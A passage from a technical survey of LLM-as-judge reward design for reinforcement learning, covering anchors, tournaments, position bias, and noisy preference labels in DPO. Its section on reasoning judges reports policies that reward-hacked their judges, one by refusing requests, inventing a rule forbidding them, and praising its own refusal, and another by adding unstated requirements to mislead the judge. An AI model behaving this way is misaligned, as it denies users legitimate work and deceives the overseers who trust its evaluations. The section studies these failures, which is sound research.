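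Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. In the results below, the policy reasoned before answering, and the judge, which also had 8 billion parameters, saw only the answer. The greedy-anchor reward is the probability of the judge's verdict token, as in the previous section.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
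|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Single-response reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Greedy anchor, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins over eight frozen anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| Wins over the other seven rollouts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |

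On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the greedy anchor with frozen ones raised the score from 35.8 to 39.4, and voting raised it to 41.3. But the replacement also increased the number of anchors from one to eight and based the reward on a count of wins instead of a probability, so the 3.6-point gain doesn't show that a frozen anchor is better than a greedy one.

With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the researchers' method, which uses eight frozen anchors, scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the greedy-anchor reward scored 31.4. The extra judge calls alone probably don't explain the gain. When the researchers gave the greedy-anchor reward the same number of calls, taking a majority vote raised its score to 32.8 and averaging the probabilities lowered it to 30.1. Comparing against several opponents was more useful than comparing repeatedly against one, though freezing the opponents could account for part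 of the difference.

The score of 30.1 is surprising because averaging over many analyses should give a less noisy version of the same reward. It suggests that differences of one or two points between these runs could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors, again with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Performance improved as they added anchors, but most of the gain came from the first 8 or 16. With 256 anchors, performance levelled off or fell slightly. They suggest that so many samples from one model repeat each other, but this repetition would explain a plateau better than a decline.

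Wang and colleagues present frozen anchors as requiring less computation than comparing all the rollouts with each other. Scoring m rollouts against n anchors takes m × n calls, while comparing the rollouts with each other takes m(m − 1)/2. With eight rollouts and eight anchors, that is 64 calls with anchors and 28 without. Anchors would take fewer calls only if there were three or fewer of them. The reported training time was nevertheless shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours against 13.2. Wang and colleagues point out that they prepared the anchors in advance, which can't explain the gap because comparing rollouts with each other requires no anchors.

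### A random rollout from the same group

The anchor can also be one of the policy's current rollouts, which requires no extra generation. *Writing-Zero* (Jia et al.) does this with an algorithm called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks one rollout from the group at random and compares the rest with it. A rollout gets +1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these values directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. A group of 16 rollouts needs 15 judge calls per vote.

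Suppose the judge ranks the 16 rollouts consistently. The rollout in place j beats 16 − j of the others and loses to j − 1. Averaged over every other rollout that could serve as the reference, its reward is

[(16 − j) − (j − 1)] / 15 = (17 − 2j) / 15

This is the rollout's win rate against the rest of the group, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On average, BRPO therefore gives the same reward as comparing all 120 pairs, with an eighth of the calls, but its reward is noisier. The eighth-best rollout averages a reward of 0.07, but in any one update it gets either +1 or −1.

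Jia and colleagues skip GRPO's normalisation because the rewards should average zero. That is true over many draws, if there are no ties or split votes, but not within a group. If the reference happens to be poor, almost every rollout gets +1, and the update makes even below-average rollouts more likely.

To limit this, the software discards a group when the sum of its rewards divided by the group size is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With a group of 16 and a consistent judge, this happens whenever the reference is among the best three or four rollouts or the worst three. The filter would discard about 40% of groups only because of an unlucky draw of the reference.

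Training with BRPO to write in Chinese raised the WritingBench score of Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, from 6.89 to 8.29, and its score on the paper's own test set from 1.23 to 3.84. Training with GRPO and a single-response reward model gave 8.87 and 2.83. The 8.87 is misleading because that policy's responses had degenerated into largely unreadable text, which WritingBench still scored highly. The BRPO policy also padded its responses less, averaging 58 units of self-justifying explanation per response, compared with 417 for the GRPO policy.

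A repeat of the comparison used a stronger, instruction-tuned starting model, and people judged 166 pairs of responses. The BRPO policy beat its starting model in 47 cases and lost in 13. Against the policy trained with the single-response reward model, it won in 28 cases and lost in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two training methods also used different judges, so none of these results measures the effect of a random anchor.

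Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, kept the random anchor but used a finer-grained reward. Their judge lists the differences between the two responses, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these scores, plus or minus points for requirements that a program can check, such as length. Ties are therefore less common than with rewards of +1 and −1. However, the judge writes new criteria for every pair, so it may score one rollout mainly on accuracy and another mainly on tone, and their scores against the same anchor are then not strictly comparable.

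One policy averaged 71.3 across five benchmarks when trained with pairwise comparisons, 69.4 when the same judge scored responses separately under similar principles, and 68.4 when trained with an ordinary reward model. More than two-thirds of the difference between pairwise comparisons and the ordinary reward model comes from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. Judging took 45% of the time for each training step, more than generating the rollouts, even with 128 processors serving the judge.

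### The best, median and worst so far

A random reference can be uninformative, so another approach is to choose opponents by their results. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for maths problems, where a program checks the final answer. When all the rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the program's check provides no training signal. In those groups, about 43% of the total, a judge compares the written reasoning.

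Rollouts finish at different times, so the judge compares each new one with the best, median and worst of those that have already arrived. For eight rollouts this takes at most 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. By the saturation argument, the comparison with the median should usually be the most informative. Comparisons with the best and worst help place rollouts near either end of the ranking.

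The software fits a Bradley-Terry score to each rollout from all the verdicts, because simple win rates would be unfair when rollouts face different opponents. The fit penalizes large scores, since a rollout that won every comparison would otherwise have an infinite score. The software then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as rewards.

Zhou and colleagues randomise the order in each comparison and add a mirrored copy of every result, so that a win for x over y also counts as a loss for y against x. The copy doesn't correct position bias, because the judge never sees the pair in the other order. Each rollout has only a few comparisons, so the random order also leaves noise in its results.

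| Training of Ministral-3-8B | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Program's verdict only | 46.3 |
| All pairs, in every group | 51.6 |
| Separate scores, only in uniform groups | 51.3 |
| All pairs, only in uniform groups | 53.5 |
| Best, median and worst, only in uniform groups | 53.9 |

Comparing with three opponents did about as well overall as comparing all pairs, with a difference of 0.4 points, and used about two-thirds of the calls. The differences were larger on individual editions of the AIME maths contest. Comparing all pairs did better by about 3 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions, while comparing with three opponents did better by 4.4 points on the 2026 edition.

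Short responses tend to finish first, so the early opponents are mostly short, and a judge that favours length could give later responses an unfair advantage. The Bradley-Terry fit corrects for an opponent's strength, but not for bias in the judge's comparisons.

### All pairs and knockouts

Comparing every pair removes the need to choose an anchor, but it exposes cycles in the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues resolve these by looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's votes. Their software processes the most lopsided pairs first and discards any later preference that would complete a cycle. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge.

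A knockout tournament needs fewer judge calls. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. The software shuffles eight reports and splits them into pairs, and the judge picks a winner from each pair. Winners receive a point and advance until one report is left, which takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. In another version, the judge picks the best two of four reports in each call, which leaves two finalists after three calls.

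A single knockout tournament gives coarse rewards because half the reports lose in the first round and score zero, including any good ones that faced the eventual winner. The researchers therefore repeated the tournament with new random groupings and added up the points. The next table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after two passes through the training data.

| Repeats | Pairs: calls | Pairs: score | Fours: calls | Fours: score |
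|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50.2 | 3 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 53.0 | 6 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 47.8 | 9 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 55.0 | 12 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 56 | 53.8 | 24 | 55.1 |

Comparing all 28 pairs and using win rates as rewards scored 50.6. Yang and colleagues report an advantage of about 4.5 points for their method, but they compare the best of ten tournament settings with a single all-pairs run. The ten settings average 51.8, which is 1.2 points above the all-pairs run.

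The scores also don't rise steadily with the number of repeats, though they would be expected to if extra repeats only reduced noise. Three repeats with pairs gave the best result after one pass through the data and the second-worst after two. Variation between training runs may therefore be larger than the effect of the tournament's design.

A method that scored each report separately, one criterion at a time, reached 50.7, about the same as comparing all pairs. The same model served as judge in both training and the test, so some of the gains could reflect the judge's preferences. *ArenaRL* found a clearer advantage for tournaments over a single greedy anchor, but mostly on one type of request.

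### A stable standard or a close contest

These papers differ on whether the anchors should change during training. Wang and colleagues argue for freezing them, because anchors drawn from the current policy change the objective as the policy changes. With frozen anchors, the objective is always the average number of wins over the reference policy, and a rising reward means that rollouts are winning more often against the same texts.

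Jia and colleagues argue the opposite. They considered using a good rollout from an earlier step as the anchor, but rejected it because the policy soon surpassed it. They give no figures, but saturation would cause this problem. The next table is for a policy whose typical score rises from 0 to 3 during training. Each cell shows the difference in preference probability between two rollouts whose scores differ by 0.4, one just above the policy's typical score and one just below.

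| Policy's typical score | Anchor moves with the policy | Anchor frozen at 0 | Anchor frozen at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.060 |

An anchor frozen at the policy's starting level loses more than four-fifths of its resolution by the end of training, while one set halfway between the starting and final levels never loses more than 40%. This could be why the best of 30 early responses made a better anchor than a random one in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But the developer has to guess how far the policy will improve, and in a long training run it could improve beyond the level of any fixed anchor.

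The closest test is in *RRC*, where one reward counts wins over seven current rollouts and another counts wins over eight frozen responses. Wang and colleagues compared the two without voting, in six combinations of policy, judge and reasoning, on five benchmarks each. The frozen version did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons, by an average of about one point, though on AlpacaEval 2 the average difference was almost zero. It also used 64 judge calls per group instead of 28, which may account for its lead. Neither version used a greedy output, so the test doesn't show whether a greedy anchor should move.

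None of these papers reports a direct experiment, which would train two policies that differ only in their anchor. One policy's responses would be compared with its own current greedy output, and the other's with the fixed greedy output of the starting model. Both runs would use the same judge, number of calls, response order and method of reading the verdict. The anchors would be identical at the start, so any later difference would come from the anchor's movement. If saturation matters more, the run with the fixed anchor should fall behind as its policy improves. If the shifting target matters more, the run with the moving anchor should be less stable from early on. Each version would need several runs, since the effects in this section are often no larger than the apparent variation between runs.

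The table gives the number of judge calls for eight rollouts, without repeated votes.

| Opponent | Calls | Does the standard move? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's greedy output | 8, or 16 in both orders | Yes | Close contests are sensitive to order |
| Best of n early responses | 16 in both orders | No | The policy can outgrow it |
| Untrained model's response | 8 | No | No signal once every rollout wins |
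| Eight frozen responses | 64 | No | Many calls, and the policy can outgrow them |
| Random rollout from the group | 7 | Yes | An unusually good or bad draw gives most rollouts the same reward |
| Best, median and worst so far | Up to 18 | Yes | Opponents depend on which rollouts finish first |
| All other rollouts | 28 | Yes | Calls grow with the square of the group size |
| Repeated knockouts | 7 per repeat in pairs, 3 in fours | Yes | Coarse rewards that depend on the draw |

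## How these biases reach the policy's updates

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. An error that adds the same amount to every reward in a group disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. But if the error raises some rewards more than others, it changes the advantages and can push the policy towards a worse rollout.

### One slot bonus, several updates

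Suppose two rollouts are compared with the same anchor. The better one has true log-odds of 0.2 of beating the anchor, and the worse one has 0. The judge adds a bonus b = 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response is in slot A.

| Slots and reward | Better rollout | Worse rollout | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.550 | 0.500 | Better rollout |
| Both rollouts in slot A | 0.668 | 0.622 | Better rollout |
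| Both rollouts in slot B | 0.426 | 0.378 | Better rollout |
| Better rollout in A, worse in B | 0.668 | 0.378 | Better rollout |
| Better rollout in B, worse in A | 0.426 | 0.622 | Worse rollout |
| Both in slot A, deterministic verdicts | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Both orders, deterministic verdicts averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 0.547 | 0.500 | Better rollout |

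When both rollouts are in slot A, the bonus raises both rewards by about 0.12, and subtracting the mean removes nearly all of it. The bonus also slightly narrows the gap between the two rewards, but with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation removes that effect too.

If the software picks each rollout's slot independently at random, the four slot combinations are equally likely. Two rollouts with different rewards always get advantages of +1 and −1, so the update favors the better rollout in three of the combinations and the worse one in the fourth.

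The problem is worse in larger groups. Suppose half the rollouts in a large group have log-odds of 0.2 and half have 0. If each rollout gets a random slot, the slot accounts for about 96% of the variance in their rewards. This extra variance increases the standard deviation that the advantages are divided by, so the two halves' advantages differ by only 0.38 on average, compared with 2 if all the rollouts share a slot.

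A developer who can make only one judge call per rollout should put every rollout for a given prompt in the same slot. A constant position bonus then acts like a change of anchor, though a very large bonus would still saturate the rewards. The slot can vary between prompts because GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt.

Normalisation can't restore information that the verdicts have lost, as in the two rows with deterministic verdicts.

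### Noise and steady drift

Random slot assignment makes position bias independent of what a rollout says. The bias can raise the score of a warm note in one group and a cold note in the next, so its effect on the policy averages out. It makes training slower and less predictable but doesn't consistently push the policy towards any style.

A slot bonus that depends on content pushes the policy in one direction. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of a condolence note in slot A if it opens with a quotation, but only 0.5 to any other note. Suppose also that two rollouts are exactly as good as the anchor, and only one opens with a quotation. In slot A, that rollout scores 0.731 and the other scores 0.622. The same thing happens with every prompt, so the policy learns to open with quotations.

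Averaging over both orders only halves this error. The quoting rollout gains 1 from coming first, while the anchor, which has no quotation, gains 0.5. The averaged probabilities are 0.554 for the quoting rollout and 0.500 for the other rollout, a gap of 0.054 instead of 0.109.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight language model, gives an equation for how fast such habits spread. Let π be the share of rollouts that show some behaviour, and let g be the number of within-group standard deviations by which their rewards exceed those of the others. The log-odds L of the behaviour then change at the rate

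dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. Behaviours with positive g become more common, those with negative g become rarer, and those with g near zero stay as common as they were. Random slots contribute nothing to g on average, but the bonus for quotations makes it positive. The factor π(1 − π) means that a habit grows slowly while it is rare. At 1% of rollouts, its log-odds change about 25 times more slowly than at 50%.

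Reflection AI estimated the constant from one training run and tested a related equation for reward growth on 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best reward in several attempts. It also used the equation for behaviours to find changes to the reward that would suppress unnecessary formatting. These tests didn't involve position bias, so they support the general mechanism but don't show how large g is for a real judge's slot bonus.

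### The Swap-Pair experiment

The most direct test of order effects in policy training comes from image generation. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. At each step, the model generated eight images for each of eight prompts. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared the images for each prompt with one another, without an anchor.

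The researchers kept the judge and its question the same and changed how the software turned the answers into rewards. In the three pairwise versions below, an image's reward is the average number of points it earns per opponent, across seven opponents.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Points for each pair | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | The winner gets 1; the earlier-sampled image always comes first | 62.6% |
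| Two-order votes | 56 | An image that wins in both orders gets 1; otherwise each gets 0.5 | 63.2% |
| Two-order log-odds (Swap-Pair) | 56 | The image with the higher total log-odds over both orders gets 1 | 66.4% |

The win rate is the share of 1,200 test prompts on which HPSv2.1, a model trained to predict human preferences between images, scored the trained generator's image higher than the original generator's. HPSv2.1 was not used to compute these rewards. Each figure averages 16 training runs of 200 steps, each with a different random seed. For each seed, all versions began with the same prompts and images. Three runs with random rewards averaged 42.2%, so the generator learned something useful from all three pairwise rewards.

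Swap-Pair beat the one-order reward by 3.84 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 7.46. Eight more runs of each version brought the gap to 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4. When the researchers continued those eight runs to 600 steps, Swap-Pair reached 74.3% and the one-order reward 68.1%.

People also preferred the Swap-Pair images, though by a small margin. Five raters compared images from the two trained generators on 300 prompts and chose Swap-Pair's 54.6% of the time (interval 50.8% to 58.3%), counting ties as half. On another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, Swap-Pair led the one-order reward by 5.1 points, but with only six runs each, the interval included zero.

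### How sampling order entered the reward

In the one-order version, the first image won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. Because the earlier-sampled image always came first, the first image in a group had slot A in all seven of its comparisons and the last had it in none. If order were the only influence, image k of eight would have an average reward of

[0.625 × (8 − k) + 0.375 × (k − 1)] / 7

The expected average falls from 0.625 for the first image sampled to 0.375 for the last, and the measured average fell from 0.625 to 0.376. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 at every place in the sampling order.

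These differences are large enough to affect GRPO's updates. If the judge's verdicts ranked eight images without ties or cycles, the rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.33. Sampling order alone would then give the first image an average advantage of about +0.38 and the last about −0.38.

Sampling order is unrelated to an image's content, so this bias should add noise without favouring any kind of image. Chang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with such noise lowering the win rate, but that the noise has not been shown to be the cause. They looked for faults in the one-order runs and found none.

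Swap-Pair makes twice as many judge calls as the one-order reward and also uses the answers differently, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Two-order voting helps to separate them because it uses the same 56 answers as Swap-Pair. It beat the one-order reward by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 5 points for each reward). Most of Swap-Pair's gain therefore seems to come from using the strength of each preference when the two orders disagree. In a separate set of close image pairs, the orders disagreed 45% of the time, and voting turned all of those pairs into ties. But Swap-Pair's 3.2-point lead over voting isn't conclusive either, because its interval runs from −0.5 to 6.9.

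Swap-Pair's extra calls reverse the order of the responses rather than repeat the same vote. The software reads the probabilities of the judge's first token, so asking the same question twice in the same order would add nothing. The extra calls lengthened a training step from 61.5 to 81.2 seconds. On the eight longer runs, Swap-Pair led the one-order version by 2.5 points after 200 steps. In the same computing time, the one-order version could have run about 264 steps, which would have reduced the lead to an estimated 2.1 points.

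If position bias caused the gap in win rate, a less biased judge should produce a smaller gap. On a public set of image pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the image that people preferred 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. UnifiedReward, a judge trained to evaluate images, did so 68.4% and 61.0% of the time. In training with a judge from the UnifiedReward family, the win rate was 2.2 points higher with both orders, at 60.7% compared with 58.5%. This fits the prediction, but the interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to 7.9 points.

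The order effect was more visible when the researchers used the judge only to pick the best of eight images. For each method, they measured the improvement in HPSv2.1 score over a random pick, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Judging in one order achieved 47.7%, voting across two orders 56.1%, and Swap-Pair 64.2%. Each wrong pick directly affects the result, whereas the thousands of reward errors in training partly cancel out.

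The results may not carry over to a text policy with a greedy anchor. When all pairs are compared, some images must come first more often than others unless the software judges each pair in both orders. With an anchor, every rollout can take the same slot without extra computation, so the reward would not depend on sampling order.

### When a third candidate changes the winner

A judge can also see all the candidates in one prompt and pick the best. Chang and colleagues found that adding an image that the judge ranks below two others can change which of those two it prefers. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from A, B and C. After the researchers added D, an image made for a different prompt, the model picked B, even though it preferred both A and B to D in pairwise comparisons.

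To find out on how many prompts the winner depended on which worse image was added, the researchers took three good images for each prompt and added up to fifty different worse images, one at a time. As a control, they did the same with up to fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image. Across five judges, the winner varied on 34% to 46% of prompts with different images and 9% to 18% with the copies. The difference for each judge was 22 to 31 percentage points.

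The same thing happens within a GRPO group. The researchers kept seven images and replaced the eighth with different images that each lost to all seven. The judge's favourite among the seven changed in 43.7% of groups, compared with 26.1% when the replacements were copies of one losing image. A rollout's advantage can therefore depend on the other rollouts in its group, even bad ones.

The order of the images had a larger effect than the extra candidate. Reordering the same eight images changed the judge's top choice in 62.5% of groups. In 89% of groups, it changed the sign of at least one image's advantage, so training would discourage an image that it would have encouraged under the original order, or the reverse.

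Averaging over eight orders, in which each image occupies every slot once, raised the trained generator's win rate from 55.0% to 62.1%, a gain of 7.1 points (interval 2.9 to 11.4). This comparison isolates the treatment of order better than the pairwise experiment does, because both versions convert the judge's probabilities into rewards in the same way. Averaging requires eight times as many calls to the judge. It also reduced the effect of replacing the eighth image from 17.6 points above the control to 11.8.

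In a pairwise prompt, a third candidate can't affect how the judge compares two rollouts, because the judge doesn't see it. If a new rollout loses to all the others, each of them gains one win and their ranking stays the same. When each rollout is compared with a single anchor, its reward also doesn't depend on the other rollouts until GRPO subtracts the group mean.

### Wrong labels in offline preference data

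Position bias takes a different form in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where π is the policy's probability for a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a positive constant. Training lowers the loss by making y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. A wrong label swaps the two, so training favours the worse response. DPO has no group mean that could remove a shared error.

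If a judge's bonus for one position exceeds the difference between the responses, position decides the label, and randomizing the order makes that label random. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order of similar summaries changed the judge's preference in 24% to 53% of pairs. If one summary in each of the changed pairs is better, judging each pair once, in random order, would mislabel 12% to 27% of all pairs because of order alone.

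Fixed slots are more dangerous when a response's source determines its slot. If a developer always puts the new model's response in slot A and the old model's in slot B, a judge that favours slot A will label the new model's response as better in most close pairs. DPO would then train the policy to imitate whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, good or bad.

Even recent commercial models can produce labels with this bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, as expected with random order. All three judges favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. At that rate, swapping the responses would change at least 20% of its verdicts. The judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. If all three judges saw the responses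 in each pair in the same order, their shared preference for the second response could explain part of the difference.

One remedy is to keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders, as Xu and colleagues did in Rubric-ARM's DPO experiments. At the flip rates in the summary study, this filter would discard between a quarter and a half of all pairs, and each remaining pair would require 2.6 to 4.3 judge calls instead of one. Because the filter removes mostly close pairs, it is likely to discard more of them as a policy improves and its responses become more alike.

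Adding the log-odds from both orders would label almost every pair. On the public image pairs, this method's labels from Qwen3-VL-8B matched people's choices 70.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a single random order. Labels for the closest pairs would still be unreliable.

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels give some idea of how much damage wrong labels do. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy on preference pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. A DPO variant designed to resist noise was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell almost as much, from 66.2% to 58.8%.

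If the share of wrong labels is known, the loss can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses a loss that equals the error-free loss on average. For an error rate ε below one half, such a loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the label reversed. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested another correction on a small model with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5 preferred the trained model to its starting point 71% of the time with the correction and 62% with ordinary DPO. Human raters preferred the trained model 67.6% and 62.6% of the time, respectively, but they compared responses to only 100 prompts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

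Position bias often causes errors in close pairs but rarely in clear ones, so a correction based on the average error rate would be too weak for close pairs and too strong for clear ones. When position alone decides the label, the error rate ε is one half, and the correction formula divides by zero because the label contains no information about which response is better.

The same 2026 paper also tested labeling errors whose probability varied between examples. Ordinary DPO's win rate over the starting model was 68.7% when an average of 20% of labels were wrong, and 56.4% when the average was 40%. These errors are more like those from position bias, but they were simulated, not made by a judge that read pairs in a particular order.

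There is also evidence that removing doubtful labels can help. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) discarded pairs whose labels disagreed with a separate reward model, and DPO did better on almost all benchmarks with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. That filter targets errors of every kind, including those a judge makes in both orders, so the result doesn't show what filtering on order consistency alone would achieve.

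### Reasoning judges in policy training

DPO learns from labels collected in advance. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that score a policy's rollouts during training. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its judgments, used those judges to train policies with GRPO, and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the trained policies.

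Most of the judges scored one response at a time, from 0 to 9. The table shows agreement with the large model on a fixed test set, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the large model | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores from the large model |
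| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores from the large model |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. A judge's accuracy on fixed responses didn't predict how useful it would be in training. The 14B judge agreed with the large model more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with the 14B judge were worse.

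The large model's high scores were also misleading, because the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. This strategy misled GPT-4.1 too. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges. A rollout's reward was its share of wins against the rest of its group, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. On fixed pairs, the judge that reasoned was 94.8% accurate and the one that didn't was 90.0% accurate. Training with the judge that didn't reason again led to open reward hacking, while training with the one that did again led to high scores through deception.

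The study varies the judge's reasoning, size and training, but it doesn't isolate the effects of order or of the anchor. The pairwise version has no anchor, and no experiment compares judging each pair in one order with judging it in both. Using both orders wouldn't necessarily have prevented the deception, because the misleading text moves with the response.

The pairwise policy did learn to exploit comparison by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and mark down the other response for ignoring them. Such text might work better in slot A, where the judge reads it before the competing answer. If so, always putting rollouts in slot A would reward the trick more strongly, as with the quotations. The study didn't measure this.

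### Text policies trained with one order or both

The text experiments described here handle order in several ways, but none trains the same policy once with one order and once with both. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues shuffle the reports before each round. This stops any report from always coming first, but the random slots still add noise to each verdict. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues add each plan's scores from both orders. Each plan comes first once, so a fixed bonus for coming first cancels when the plans are compared.

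Two other systems reduce the bias while training the reward model. In their framework with best-of-n anchors, Xu and colleagues penalise judgments that don't reverse when the responses swap places. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a similar penalty. If the model predicts a difference of d + b for a pair in one order and −d + b in the other, the penalty is

[(d + b) − (d − b)]² = 4b²

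The penalty acts on the bias of each pair separately, so biases in opposite directions don't cancel. The policy then receives a reward for beating a reference answer. The Nanbeige developers report improvements after this stage of training, but they compare the results with earlier stages, not with the same stage run without the penalty.

Small text experiments could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the image study. In that study, Swap-Pair led the reward from a single prompt with all eight images by only 1.1 points over the first three seeds, but by 11.4 points over 16 seeds. If text policies also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment would need about 25 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.
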